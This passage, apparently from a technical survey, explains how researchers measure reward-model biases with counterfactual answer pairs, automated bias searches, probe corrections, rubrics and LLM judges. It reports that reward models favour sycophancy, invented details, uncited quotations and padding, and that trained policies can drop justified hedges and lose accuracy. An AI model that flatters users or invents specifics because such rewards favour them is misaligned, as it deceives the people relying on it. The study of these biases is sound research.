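A table of errors can show which kind of answer a reward model favours, but not which features of those answers raise the score. To find out, researchers edit an answer to change only one feature, score both versions with the reward model on the same prompt, and average the difference in score over many prompts. The two versions are called a counterfactual pair.

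Comparing unedited answers is easier but can mislead. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dataset whose gloomy answers also contain more typos. The typos alone could lower the gloomy answers' average score, so a reward model that ignores mood could appear to prefer cheerful answers.

### Three measures on ten pairs

The most direct measure is the average effect of the feature on the score:

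effect = average of (r_with − r_without) over all pairs

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, use two others. Skew is the share of pairs in which the version with the feature scores higher. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the reward model's choice differs from that of most human raters. (In statistics the word usually means something else, a mismatch between stated probabilities and actual frequencies.)

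Suppose the feature is jargon, and ten invented pairs come out as follows.

| Pair | Score with jargon minus score without | Model's choice | People's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.2 | Jargon | Jargon |
| 2 | +0.4 | Jargon | Plain |
| 3 | +0.9 | Jargon | Jargon |
| 4 | −0.3 | Plain | Jargon |
| 5 | +2.1 | Jargon | Jargon |
| 6 | +0.1 | Jargon | Plain |
| 7 | −0.8 | Plain | Plain |
| 8 | +0.6 | Jargon | Plain |
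| 9 | +0.2 | Jargon | Plain |
| 10 | −0.4 | Plain | Plain |

The gaps across the ten pairs add up to 4.0, so the average effect is 0.4. The model favours jargon in seven pairs, a skew of 70%, while people favour it in four. The model and people disagree on pairs 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9, so miscalibration is 50%.

A single pair can dominate the average effect, as pair 5 does here by supplying more than half of it. Skew, like accuracy, ignores the size of the gaps, so pairs 5 and 6 count the same. The model and people can also have the same skew but choose differently on individual pairs. If people had also chosen jargon in seven of the ten pairs, miscalibration could still be anything from 0% to 60%, depending on which seven.

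### Rewriting twice

Researchers usually have a language model do the editing, and it rarely changes only what they asked for. When Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o change the mood of a text, it nearly always corrected the typos as well.

Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for a cheerful tone and 0.5 for clean spelling, and that rewriting an answer to change its tone also fixes its typos. A gloomy answer with typos scores 2 and its cheerful rewrite scores 3.5, so cheerfulness seems to be worth 1.5 points. A cheerful answer with typos scores 3 and its gloomy rewrite scores 2.5, so cheerfulness seems to be worth only 0.5.

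*RATE* corrects for this by rewriting the answer a second time to reverse the first change, then comparing the two rewrites instead of using the original. In the first case, turning the cheerful rewrite gloomy again gives an answer that scores 2.5. Both rewrites have clean spelling, so they differ by the correct 1 point. The difference in the second case is also 1 point.

The proof that this works needs two assumptions. The side effects of a rewrite must not depend on its direction, and they must add the same amount to the score whether or not the feature is present. The first assumption is doubtful for many features. Making an answer more technical tends to add words and making it plainer tends to remove them, so a difference in length remains after both rewrites.

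One of the sample pairs in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, meant to illustrate length, has this kind of problem. The short version says that exercise reduces stress and improves cardiovascular health. The long version also recommends at least 30 minutes a day, mentions cortisol levels, and says that people "may experience" the benefits. A reward model that scores the long version higher might be responding to the length, the extra advice or the technical vocabulary.

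### Five features, with people as the reference

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features common in text written by language models. The last column of the table shows the result of trying to correct the reward models by further training.

| Feature | What the edit does to an answer about exercise | Change in miscalibration after corrective training |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Pads it out | −3.4 points |
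| Structure | Turns the benefits into a numbered list | +4.7 points |
| Jargon | Replaces "blood pressure" with "hemodynamic homeostasis" | −17.1 points |
| Sycophancy | Opens with "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" | +3.8 points |
| Vagueness | Replaces specific claims with remarks about health and well-being | −22.8 points |

Each feature had 100 questions. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, for example about whether modern art is lazy. For vagueness, they mostly used human-written questions about language technology, because a vague answer to a scientific question is clearly a fault. GPT-4o wrote the answers, the researchers used the double rewrite to make the pairs, and three people judged each pair. The four reward models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters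 and were all trained on the same preference pairs, published by the company Skywork.

The reward models scored the structured version higher in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version higher in 60.1%. Averaged over all five features, they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. For vagueness and jargon, they disagreed in more than 50% of pairs, so reversing the models' choices would have predicted people's choices better.

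The 89.5% figure for structure is the weakest evidence of bias, because people liked the lists too. Miscalibration for structure was only about 15%, the lowest of the five. For sycophancy, the reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, but disagreed with them on about 40% of the pairs, so they were often rewarding flattery where people didn't prefer it. Three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the flattering version in 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

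With 100 judged pairs per feature, each human percentage has a margin of error of up to ten points. The miscalibration figures may also be somewhat too high, because the formula counts any pair without a majority for the edited version as a vote against it. For every feature except vagueness, the raters came from the online platform Prolific and could answer "tie", which counts as a disagreement whenever the model scores the edited version higher.

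Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the same features in 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. The labellers had chosen the answer with list formatting in 65.5% of the pairs where only one answer had it, and the answer with jargon in 54.4% of the equivalent pairs. On the edited pairs, a feature's presence had an average correlation of +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's. They conclude that training turns weak patterns in the data into strong preferences.

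That is plausible, but the comparison alone can't establish it, since all four models learned from the same data and there was no model trained on balanced data for comparison. The corrective training is better evidence. The researchers added pairs in which the rejected answer had the feature and the chosen one did not, and skew fell for all five features. So training data can change these preferences, whatever first caused them. Average miscalibration dropped from 39.4% to 32.5%, but it rose for structure and sycophancy. The models had not favoured those two features more often than people did, so training against them moved the models further from people's preferences.

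### Correct answers as the reference

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) avoids human raters, who are expensive and have biases of their own, by using questions with known answers. A feature then counts as a bias if it makes a reward model prefer a wrong answer to a right one. The paper tests four recent reward models and one from 2023 based on the small language model DeBERTa.

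To test length, they had a small Llama model attempt each of a set of school maths problems 100 times. For each problem, they picked a correct solution, averaging about 171 words, and an incorrect one, averaging about 184. They then had the same model pad out the correct solution to about 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

| Reward model | Correct solution concise | Correct solution padded |
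|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when both were the same length, and its 83.7% on padded solutions came from their length. The newer models favor shorter answers. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers and seem to have overcorrected. Part of the drop could be justified if the padding introduced mistakes, but the AllenAI model's 25-point drop seems too large for that alone to explain.

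All four newer reward models still tended to give higher scores to longer answers across RewardBench 2, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. Longer answers there may be better, or may belong to prompts that attract higher scores. The edited maths solutions showed the opposite pattern, but that doesn't establish that newer models penalise length in general. Anyone reporting "length bias" therefore needs to name the test used.

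The hedging test added a fixed phrase, changing "The answer is 12" to "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 12". Because no language model rewrote the answers, the pairs differ only in the hedge, but the result covers only this wording. Across four sets of questions, hedging the correct answer lowered the rate at which it beat an incorrect one by an average of 22.6 percentage points, with drops ranging from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. On the maths questions, the Llama-based Skywork model scored a hedged correct answer above an unhedged incorrect one only 26.5% of the time. Training a policy on such scores would encourage it to leave out hedges, even when the uncertainty is justified.

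The next two tests change the prompt instead of the answer. Scores for different prompts aren't comparable, so Fein and colleagues compared which answer scored highest for each prompt. In one test, they changed the correct option's position in a list of choices. This affected accuracy in all five models. DeBERTa was more accurate when the correct option came last, and the others were mostly more accurate when it came first. The size of the effect depended heavily on the subject. For the Llama-based Skywork model, the difference in accuracy between first and last position was 24 points on maths and zero on BigBench, a mixed set of reasoning tasks.

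In the other test, they added a sentence in which the user suggests an answer. They kept only questions the reward model got right without a suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models switched to it in 24% to 63% of cases. Some of this switching may not be deference, because DeBERTa also switched away from the right answer in 40% of cases when the user suggested it. This suggests that almost any addition to the prompt can disrupt its ranking.

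Fein and colleagues also asked whether reward models favour the writing style of particular language models. They calculated how much more probable each of 4,800 answers was under one language model than under nine others, then correlated that with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. This evidence is weaker than the rest because nobody edited the answers, so a model family whose answers are better would produce the same correlation, and because the calculation pools scores from 2,400 different prompts.

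### Removing a preference with a probe

If a feature shifts the score, there must be some trace of it in the reward model's internal numbers. Fein and colleagues looked for that trace and subtracted it without retraining the model.

Just before its last layer, a reward model has turned the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, the vector h. The researchers recorded h for a few hundred answers with the feature and a few hundred without. They averaged each group, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the result to length 1. The resulting vector p, called a linear probe, points in the direction in which the feature moves h. For any new answer, p·h measures how far h extends in that direction, and the correction takes that part out:

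h_new = h − α (p·h) p

Setting α = 1 removes the whole component, and a smaller α removes part of it. The last layer then calculates the score from h_new. For example, suppose h = (3, 4), p = (1, 0), and the last layer weights the two numbers by 0.5 and 1. The original score is 0.5 × 3 + 4 = 5.5. With α = 1, the correction changes h to (0, 4) and the score to 4. If the last layer gave the first number no weight, the correction would not change the score, because the model would represent the feature without rewarding it.

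For length, the correction raised the AllenAI model's accuracy on padded solutions from 56.2% to 75.5% but lowered DeBERTa's from 83.7% to 46.6%, about the level of guessing. It made no significant difference to the Llama-based Skywork model. The correction almost eliminated the hedging penalty in all five models but reduced order effects in only some.

The correction worked poorly for sycophancy, because the probe's direction separates agreeing with the user from disagreeing, and agreeing is often right. When the user suggested the right answer to maths questions that the AllenAI model had got wrong by itself, the model chose it 96.3% of the time before the correction and 27.6% after, barely better than guessing among four options. The model also accepted wrong suggestions on maths more often after the correction. Fein and colleagues concluded that sycophancy is too entangled with useful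 signals for a single direction to capture it, and thought the same of sensitivity to writing style.

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% both before and after the researchers removed the hedging direction. They present this as evidence that the correction does no damage. It also means that the reward models got the same average score with a hedging penalty of 22.6 points as with almost none.

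### Telling a bias from a mistake

A reward model may prefer a wrong answer with impressive citations because of the citations or because it lacks knowledge of the subject. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced JudgeBiasBench to try to separate these causes. The benchmark starts from pairs in which people have marked the better answer. A language model removes a feature from the better answer and adds it to the worse one. A second, stronger model then checks that the better answer is still better, and the researchers discard pairs that fail. Nine of the benchmark's twelve biases apply to scalar reward models, including citations, attractive formatting, emotional tone and statements of the writer's gender or race.

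The main measure, the bias sensitivity rate, counts only pairs that the model ranked correctly before the edit:

rate = (pairs right before and wrong after) / (pairs right before)

The Llama-based Skywork model and another 8-billion-parameter model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, had almost the same accuracy on the unedited pairs (83.0% and 83.1%), but their bias sensitivity rates were 11.4% and 23.3%.

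Even that comparison understates the difference. The edits should only make the pairs harder, but they also turned some wrong choices into right ones. For the Skywork model, 288 of 3,004 choices went from right to wrong and 243 went from wrong to right, a net loss of 1.5 points of accuracy that Zhou and colleagues could not distinguish from chance at the usual threshold. For the other model, the counts were 588 and 161, a net loss of 14.2 points. Most of the Skywork model's 11.4% therefore looks like an effect of rewriting itself, and anyone publishing such a rate should report the flips in both directions.

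Whether a preference for a feature is justified can also depend on what else is in the answer. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) accept a preference for the longer answer if its content is better, but count it as length bias if the content is the same or worse. To apply this rule, they make several versions of each answer that differ in length but not in content. They sort lengths into five bins to confirm that the length changed and use a classifier to confirm that the meaning stayed the same.

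Kim and colleagues then test whether length alone can reverse a choice. Suppose a reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B. They make five variants of A at about B's length and five of B at about A's length, and repeat the comparison with each. If the preference flips in six of the ten comparisons, the flip ratio is 0.6. They treat any pair with a ratio above 0.5 as biased. The method classifies each pair as biased or unbiased without new human ratings, but the result depends on what the classifier labels as the same content.

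### Pairs from real choices

Another way to avoid imperfect edits is to compare unedited answers. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 real votes from Chatbot Arena to test their correction method, BiasReducer. In each case, the voter chose the shorter of two answers, and the rejected answer was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. Five reward models agreed with the voters on only 32.8% of these pairs on average. That is well below chance, so the models clearly leaned towards the longer answers or towards something that goes with length, such as thoroughness.

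However, the set leaves out every vote for the longer answer, so a reward model that always picked the shorter one would score 100%. BiasReducer raised average accuracy by 18.0 points, which shows that it weakened the preference for longer answers. To find out whether it overcorrected, the researchers would also need pairs in which people preferred the longer answer.

BiasReducer edits only the last layer, and picks from corrections for seven features, such as length, confidence and emoji, according to how strongly each affects the scores on a given dataset. Liu and colleagues found that the most useful corrections differed between reward models and between datasets. On JudgeBiasBench, the single correction that worked best on their training data added 1.0 point, while choosing one to suit the test data added 6.0. On RM-Bench-Hard, the two approaches did about equally well. A bias measured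 on one set of prompts may therefore be a poor guide to bias on another. They also reserved one internal dimension for changes common to all rewrites, so that the editing model's habits would not be counted as one of the seven features.

### Features outside the test

Every experiment so far tests a feature that somebody already suspected of affecting the reward. A reward model could pass all of them and still strongly prefer a feature that nobody thought to vary, so some researchers now have language models propose features to test.

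Correcting a known bias can make this problem worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty for every token of the answer. At the highest penalty, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, but the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. A test of length alone would have missed both of these changes. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training. Hedges take up words and reward models score them lower anyway, so cutting them may have been an easy way to shorten answers.

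The same researchers re-examined a published method for removing length bias from scores. Across all prompts combined, the method cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But within individual prompts, where the policy makes its choice, all four recent reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction. For three of them, this preference was stronger than their original length preference in either direction.

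Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that overshoots or shifts the preference to another feature, even if the true quality of every answer is known. The outcome depends on which answers the policy later produces, and the fixed set doesn't contain that information. They recommend using the corrected reward model for best-of-n selection or a short training run, with at least two different starting models, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. They reviewed 30 published correction methods and found none with enough reported results to show that the method removed a bias instead of moving it.

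## Automated search for unknown preferences

In an automated search, a language model reads scored answers and suggests what the reward model may favour, and a program then tests each suggestion. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) built such a search in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* and ran it on Skywork-V2-8B, the Llama-based reward model that came first on RewardBench 2.

### Proposing and testing features

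The researchers wrote 20 topics by hand, from Python debugging to requests to affirm a conspiracy theory, and had language models turn each topic into a set of user prompts. Six open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters answered the prompts, and Skywork-V2-8B scored the answers.

1. A language model sees several answers to one prompt, sorted by score, and suggests features that could explain the order. The researchers reverse the scores it sees and ask what the "low-scoring" answers have in common, which steers it towards features that look like faults. They don't mention reward model biases, so that it won't just list the well-known ones.
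2. A second model rewrites answers to add each suggested feature and change as little else as possible. Each original and its rewrite form a counterfactual pair.
3. Skywork-V2-8B scores both versions, and an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, says which it prefers.
4. The program drops the features that raise the score least and those that the judge likes most.
5. A language model writes four variations on each surviving feature, and the search returns to step 2.

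Whether a feature A is kept depends on two numbers. R(A) is its average effect on the reward, calculated over the pairs as before. J(A) is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with A, counting a tie as half.

Wang and colleagues call a feature A a bias if R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5, meaning the reward model favours the feature and the judge disfavours it. Each run tests 320 features over five rounds. The researchers then test the remaining features on new prompts with three rewriting models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, because a side effect of one model's editing is less likely to appear in all three. Afterwards, they remove duplicates by hand, along with any feature they don't consider undesirable themselves.

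### What the search found

The search produced 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. Ten of these candidates passed a strict significance test for both the reward model and the judge on a final set of unseen prompts. The table shows seven of these ten, with the range over the three rewriters.

| Topic | Added feature | Reward gain | Judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political opinions | Triple spaces between words | 1.00 to 1.27 | 0.02 |
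| Made-up events | Uncited quotation from a named official or agency | 1.10 to 1.29 | 0.08 to 0.18 |
| The model's consciousness | Claim to learn continuously | 0.57 to 0.95 | 0.11 to 0.12 |
| The model's consciousness | Explanations of terms in brackets | 1.47 to 2.16 | 0.26 to 0.39 |
| Conspiracy beliefs | Advice to see a mental health professional if the topic is distressing | 2.46 to 3.20 | 0.17 to 0.26 |
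| Unethical requests | Steps for reporting the behaviour | 0.58 to 2.07 | 0.12 to 0.33 |
| Unethical requests | Common mistakes that get people caught | 0.12 to 1.87 | 0.21 to 0.57 |

Ending an answer about Python with "Hope this helps!" was one of the candidates that failed. It raised the reward by about 0.9, but the judge did not favor answers with or without it, so it counts as a preference rather than a bias.

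The evidence for the last row of the table is weaker than "confirmed" suggests. The significance test required each measure to hold under at least two rewriters, but the two could differ between measures. Both measures clearly held only with OpenAI's rewriter. The judge slightly preferred the added text with Anthropic's rewriter, and the reward barely moved with xAI's. The same is true of one confirmed feature not in the table, encouraging conspiracy believers to document their observations.

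Repeated rounds of search can find preferences that few people would think to test, such as the one for triple spaces. None of the sampled answers contained triple spaces, but one had a typo, so the search began with "minor spelling or typographical errors", which lowered the reward by 0.40. The next variation, doubled words, lowered it more. "Extra spacing between words" then raised the reward by 0.91, and "triple spaces" followed in the next round.

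Wang and colleagues then tested triple spaces on all 20 topics. The reward clearly rose in 11, fell in 7 and showed no clear change in 2, with effects ranging from +2.37 for conspiracy beliefs to −3.68 for workplace emails. The average effect was only 0.07, so a pooled test would have found almost nothing. Similarly, lists barely changed the reward on a broad mix of prompts (+0.02) but raised it by 2.30 on requests for how-to guides. A report that gives one figure per feature can therefore hide strong preferences that apply only to certain requests.

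The uncited quotations led the researchers to write a broader feature by hand: specific but false details about an event that never happened. Adding these details raised the reward by 2.52 on average, but the judge preferred the version with them in only 15.6% of pairs. With β = 0.5, training on a reward gap of 2.52 would multiply the odds of the invented version by about 150. The gain is unlikely to come from rewriters turning refusals into answers, because they were instructed not to. A general preference for specific detail could explain it, since a reward model often can't distinguish false details from true ones. Wang and colleagues warn that a description found by the search may be a special case of a broader preference, or may only accompany the real cause. The effect on a user who asks about a fictitious event would be equally bad whichever explanation is right.

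Length is a more serious complication. Several of the printed examples start from refusals such as "I can't fulfill that request." One rewrite adds a mention of the common mistakes that get gatecrashers caught, which turns those 5 words into 29. The rewriters were supposed to keep the length about the same, but that is impossible with such a short answer. Part of the reward gain in these topics may come from saying anything beyond a bare refusal. The triple spaces don't have this problem because they add no words.

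To save money, the researchers also compared rewrites with untouched originals, whereas *RATE* recommends comparing two rewrites. Using three rewriter models reduces the influence of any one model's habits, but not of habits that all three share. The researchers had GPT-5 mini grade how well each rewrite changed only the intended feature, and most rewrites scored 9 or 10 out of 10.

A policy may never learn some of these preferences. By the policy formula with β = 0.5, a gap of 1.2 multiplies the odds of an answer by about 11, but if the starting model almost never writes triple spaces, the trained policy will still rarely write them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but say it is hard to predict which behaviours will come up during training. Invented quotations are a greater concern, because language models already produce them.

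### What a search can miss

The search may have missed biases in the 13 topics where it found none. To estimate how much it overlooks, Wang and colleagues planted biases. They used one reward model to produce both the reward model's score and the judge's score. Whenever an answer had the planted feature, they added a fixed amount to the reward model's score and subtracted the same amount from the judge's, then added random noise to both. The three planted features were section headings, lists, and openings such as "Sure" or "Certainly". Wang and colleagues then checked whether the first step of the search proposed the planted feature.

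The language model often suggested the planted features, even when the noise was much larger than their effect. This may only mean that language models suggest headings, lists and cheerful openings whatever the scores are. The researchers also concluded that this step doesn't strictly depend on what separates high-scoring answers from low-scoring ones. They think the search probably hasn't missed any obvious and pervasive bias, which is reasonable, but a test with three well-known features provides little evidence about obscure ones.

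How often a feature appeared in the answers affected the first step's success more than noise did. The first step did best when a fair share of the answers had the feature and a fair share lacked it, though each success rate comes from only ten trials. Finding rare features therefore depends on the later rounds of variation. In a comparison on six topics, five rounds with four variations each found more and stronger biases than a single round with the same total of 320 features. The researchers ran each set-up only once and say that firm conclusions would need more runs.

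REFORM, a method from *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), searches for wrongly scored answers rather than descriptions. A language model trained to give good answers writes one token at a time. At each step, the method picks a token that gives a low reward from the model's most likely next tokens, while keeping the text fluent. The result should be a good answer with a low score. In the paper's example, a user asks how to make a bomb, and the search produces "It's DANGEROUS to make a BOMB". To find bad answers with high scores, the method starts from a model trained on reversed preferences and picks tokens that raise the reward.

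Pathmanathan and Huang generated such answers for 5% of the training pairs, corrected their labels, and retrained the reward model. The 2026 version of the paper, *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, reports that this improved robustness by 35% to 45% on average. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another. Pathmanathan and Huang point out that REFORM finds examples of failures but not the reasons for them, so someone still has to work out what the examples have in common.

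### Rubrics that imitate a reward model

*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) aims to describe a reward model's preferences all at once. Its method, Automated Rubric Grader Optimization (ARGO), trains a language model to write rubrics that lead an LLM judge to make the same choices as the reward model. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) searched for written principles from which a language model could reconstruct the choices in a preference dataset. ARGO applies a similar idea to a reward model trained on such data.

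For each pair of answers, the reward model gives a probability p that A beats B, and the judge, following the rubric, gives a probability q. ARGO looks for the rubric that minimises the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

KL = p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The divergence is zero when p and q are equal and grows as they move apart. Suppose the reward model scores A two points above B, so p is 88%. A rubric that leads the judge to a q of 80% has a divergence of 0.02, while one that leads it to 30% has a divergence of 0.74. When the reward model is nearly undecided, the divergence stays close to zero even if the judge leans slightly the other way.

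In each round of training, the language model writes a batch of rubrics, and a fixed reasoning model applies each one to a set of answer pairs. Reinforcement learning then makes rubrics with high agreement more likely, and notes on what worked go into the prompt for the next batch.

Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models, one trained on choices by people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and one on choices by experts in OpenAI's policies. The table compares excerpts from one of the best rubrics for each model.

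| | General users | Policy experts |
|---|---|---|
| First criterion | Addressing the request directly | Delivering exactly what the user asked for, with few extras |
| Place of accuracy | Fourth of eight | Second of six |
| When information is missing | Penalises refusing to guess if the user invites speculation | Favours a targeted question or a short refusal |
| Tone | Warm and confident, accepting the user's premise | Natural, without excessive validation |

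The general users' rubric ranks concrete deliverables such as code, lists and plans second and accuracy fourth, with deliverables "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". Sodhi and colleagues worry that a policy trained on such a reward model could confidently deliver what people ask for while making more things up.

The contrast between the two groups is harder to interpret because they also saw different prompts and answers. If the general users asked for more lists and code, concrete deliverables would rank higher in their rubric even if both groups had the same taste. Sodhi and colleagues say the differences reflect both the groups' tastes and the prompts and answers they saw. Scoring the same pairs with both reward models would help separate these two influences.

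The order of criteria also depends partly on the judge. During training, the experts' rubrics changed from elaborate systems of caps and overrides to plain lists of criteria, and agreement improved even though the reward model stayed the same. The later rubrics were easier for the judge to apply, so a rubric is better read as an instruction that gets a particular judge to imitate the reward model than as a description of what the reward model computes.

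For general users, the final rubrics were about 76% accurate, compared with about 64% for rubrics fitted directly to the users' choices. Sodhi and colleagues suggest that the reward model smooths out noise in human choices, which gives a cleaner signal to fit. Elsewhere they define accuracy as agreement with the reward model. If that definition applies here, the final rubrics had an advantage because they were tested against the same target they were trained on. Either way, the 12-point gap doesn't show that the final rubrics describe people's preferences better.

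The rubric agrees with the reward model on 76% of pairs, which is better than chance, but they disagree on about one pair in four. Some of those pairs may be near-ties that hardly matter, while others may involve preferences missing from the rubric, and we can't tell which from the average. Even perfect agreement would cover only the kinds of answers in the dataset. If those answers all had normal spacing, a rubric could match every choice Skywork-V2-8B made and still omit its preference about triple spaces.

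A rubric can also predict choices for the wrong reason. Suppose a reward model scores answers only by counting list items. Answers with plans, names or instructions usually contain lists, so a judge told to favour concrete deliverables would mostly agree with the reward model. The rubric would look accurate, and a developer who read it might try to correct a preference the reward model doesn't have.

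ARGO's most convincing result comes from a reward model for web pages. When Sodhi and colleagues ran ARGO on it, the resulting rubric ranked content, layout and typography above whether the page worked. They also show a pair in which the reward model preferred the better-looking page even though its buttons were broken. The reward model had learned from human raters who compared the pages' appearance, and the rubric made clear that their comparisons had missed whether the pages worked.

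The researchers name two further limits. A single rubric per domain may be too coarse, since a sales report and a legal document have different requirements. Nobody has yet shown that deleting an unwanted criterion from a rubric and training on the edited version produces a better policy.

### Checking an explanation in both directions

Editing the answers can show whether a described feature actually affects the score. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained small language models to explain individual choices and tested each explanation with two edits. The explainer sees a prompt and two answers, knows which scored higher, and suggests features that may account for the difference. A suggestion passes if both of these hold:

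r(lower answer with the feature added) > r(lower answer)

r(higher answer with the feature removed) < r(higher answer)

GPT-4o wrote the explanations for the first stage of training. He et al. then used DPO to make the explainer favour suggestions that passed both checks over ones that didn't.

In one example, a user asks "Why can cattle fly?" and the suggested feature is answering directly before giving context. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of a muddled answer raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03. But that answer had also claimed that cattle have wings, so the new sentence may have helped by being correct rather than direct. The opposite edit is better evidence because it didn't change the facts. It moved the conclusion of a good answer from the beginning to after the reasons, and lowered the score from 7.06 to 5.75.

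Across three reward models, 38% to 48% of the trained explainers' suggestions passed both checks, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without special training. If the edits moved scores up or down at random, about 25% would pass, since any change in the right direction counts, however small. Training on feedback from the reward model therefore helps, but more than half of the suggestions still fail.

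He and colleagues also gave a judge each suggested feature alone and asked which of the two answers fitted it better. The judge picked the higher-scoring answer in 82% to 92% of cases. In the best set-up, 92% of suggested features matched the reward model's choice, but only 48% passed both edits. Matching was easy because the explainer already knew which answer had won, and some edits may have failed for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Still, a description can fit a choice well without naming its cause. ARGO's rubrics were tested on new pairs, which is a harder test of prediction, but they were not tested with edits.

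The explainer also found six suspected biases in a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B, including biases toward padding, polished language and invented precision. As an example of invented precision, He and colleagues take the answer "You can expect around 70% accuracy" and add that this holds with "roughly 80–90% confidence", a figure with no basis in the question. Retraining the model on pairs in which the worse answer had such features raised its score on JudgeBiasBench from 69.0 to 74.5, while the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 70.1. Another reward model improved from 62.6 to 70.4 with the targeted data and to 65.1 with ordinary data. For a newer Skywork model, the targeted data did hardly better than ordinary data (76.6 against 76.4).

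### An LLM judge as referee

Wang and colleagues define a bias as a disagreement between the reward model and a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Using this judge as the reference is legitimate as long as readers know which model it is. But the judge may disfavor something that people would welcome, or it may share one of the reward model's faults, in which case the search won't report that fault.

The advice to see a mental health professional may be an example of the former. It raised the reward more than any other confirmed "bias", and the judge preferred the answer without it about four times out of five. Most people would probably call the advice sensible for a user in distress, but none of the three users in the printed examples mentions distress. One asks for confirmation that the rapper Tupac Shakur is alive in Cuba, and the rewritten reply adds that a professional might help if the topic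 is upsetting. Some readers will find that patronising and others harmless. The researchers kept the feature after a manual check, so they evidently agreed with the judge, but they didn't ask users or clinicians.

Expressions of uncertainty could produce similar false alarms. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites a finding by Lee and colleagues that LLM judges penalise such expressions while people do not. If such a judge assessed a reward model, the model might look biased for favouring justified caution.

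Shared faults worry me more, because the search doesn't report them. If both the reward model and the judge favour flattery, R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is above 0.5, so the search discards the feature. This is plausible, since the LLM judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose flattering answers far more often than people did. The same could happen with length, since *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites evidence that reward models, like LLM judges, favour longer responses. The search could also miss the penalty for hedging that Fein and colleagues measured, if the judge penalises hedging too.

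Using a stronger judge may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 language models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even across companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake, so it overrates models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that all the judges it tested gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. In these experiments, the judges graded language models, not reward models, but a reward model also starts out as a language model.

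A panel of judges helps only partly. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites evidence that juries of smaller models from different vendors can reduce bias. However, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) points out that adding judges addresses differences between them but not biases they share. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) concludes more generally that agreement between a judge and the model under test isn't necessarily independent verification.

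Wang and colleagues expect the choice of judge not to matter much, provided that it is capable and broadly shares human values. They print random examples so that readers can see that the rewritten answers are worse. These examples are persuasive for triple spaces and invented quotations. They also note that the method can compare any two models, even if neither is better, and find what one likes and the other dislikes. I think it is safest to read the results as this kind of difference between two models.

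RewardExplainer instead used human labels to find its six suspected biases. A feature had to pass both edits and come from a pair in which the reward model disagreed with a human label. This step therefore didn't rely on a judge's taste, although GPT-5.5 still filtered the final list. But people may have rejected an answer for a reason unrelated to the feature, such as a factual error. He et al. also don't say where the 50 pairs for this search came from. If they came from the main dataset, UltraFeedback, the "human" labels were ratings by another LLM.

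Having people judge the 17 final candidates would be affordable. At 100 pairs per candidate and one rater per pair, it would take 1,700 judgements, not many more than the 1,500 that Bharadwaj and colleagues collected for their five features. This would catch false alarms but not faults that the judge shares with the reward model, because the judge has already removed features with those faults from the search. To find them, a developer would have to run the search without the judge, list every feature that strongly raises the reward, and let people decide which ones are faults.

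## Scoring every one-word answer

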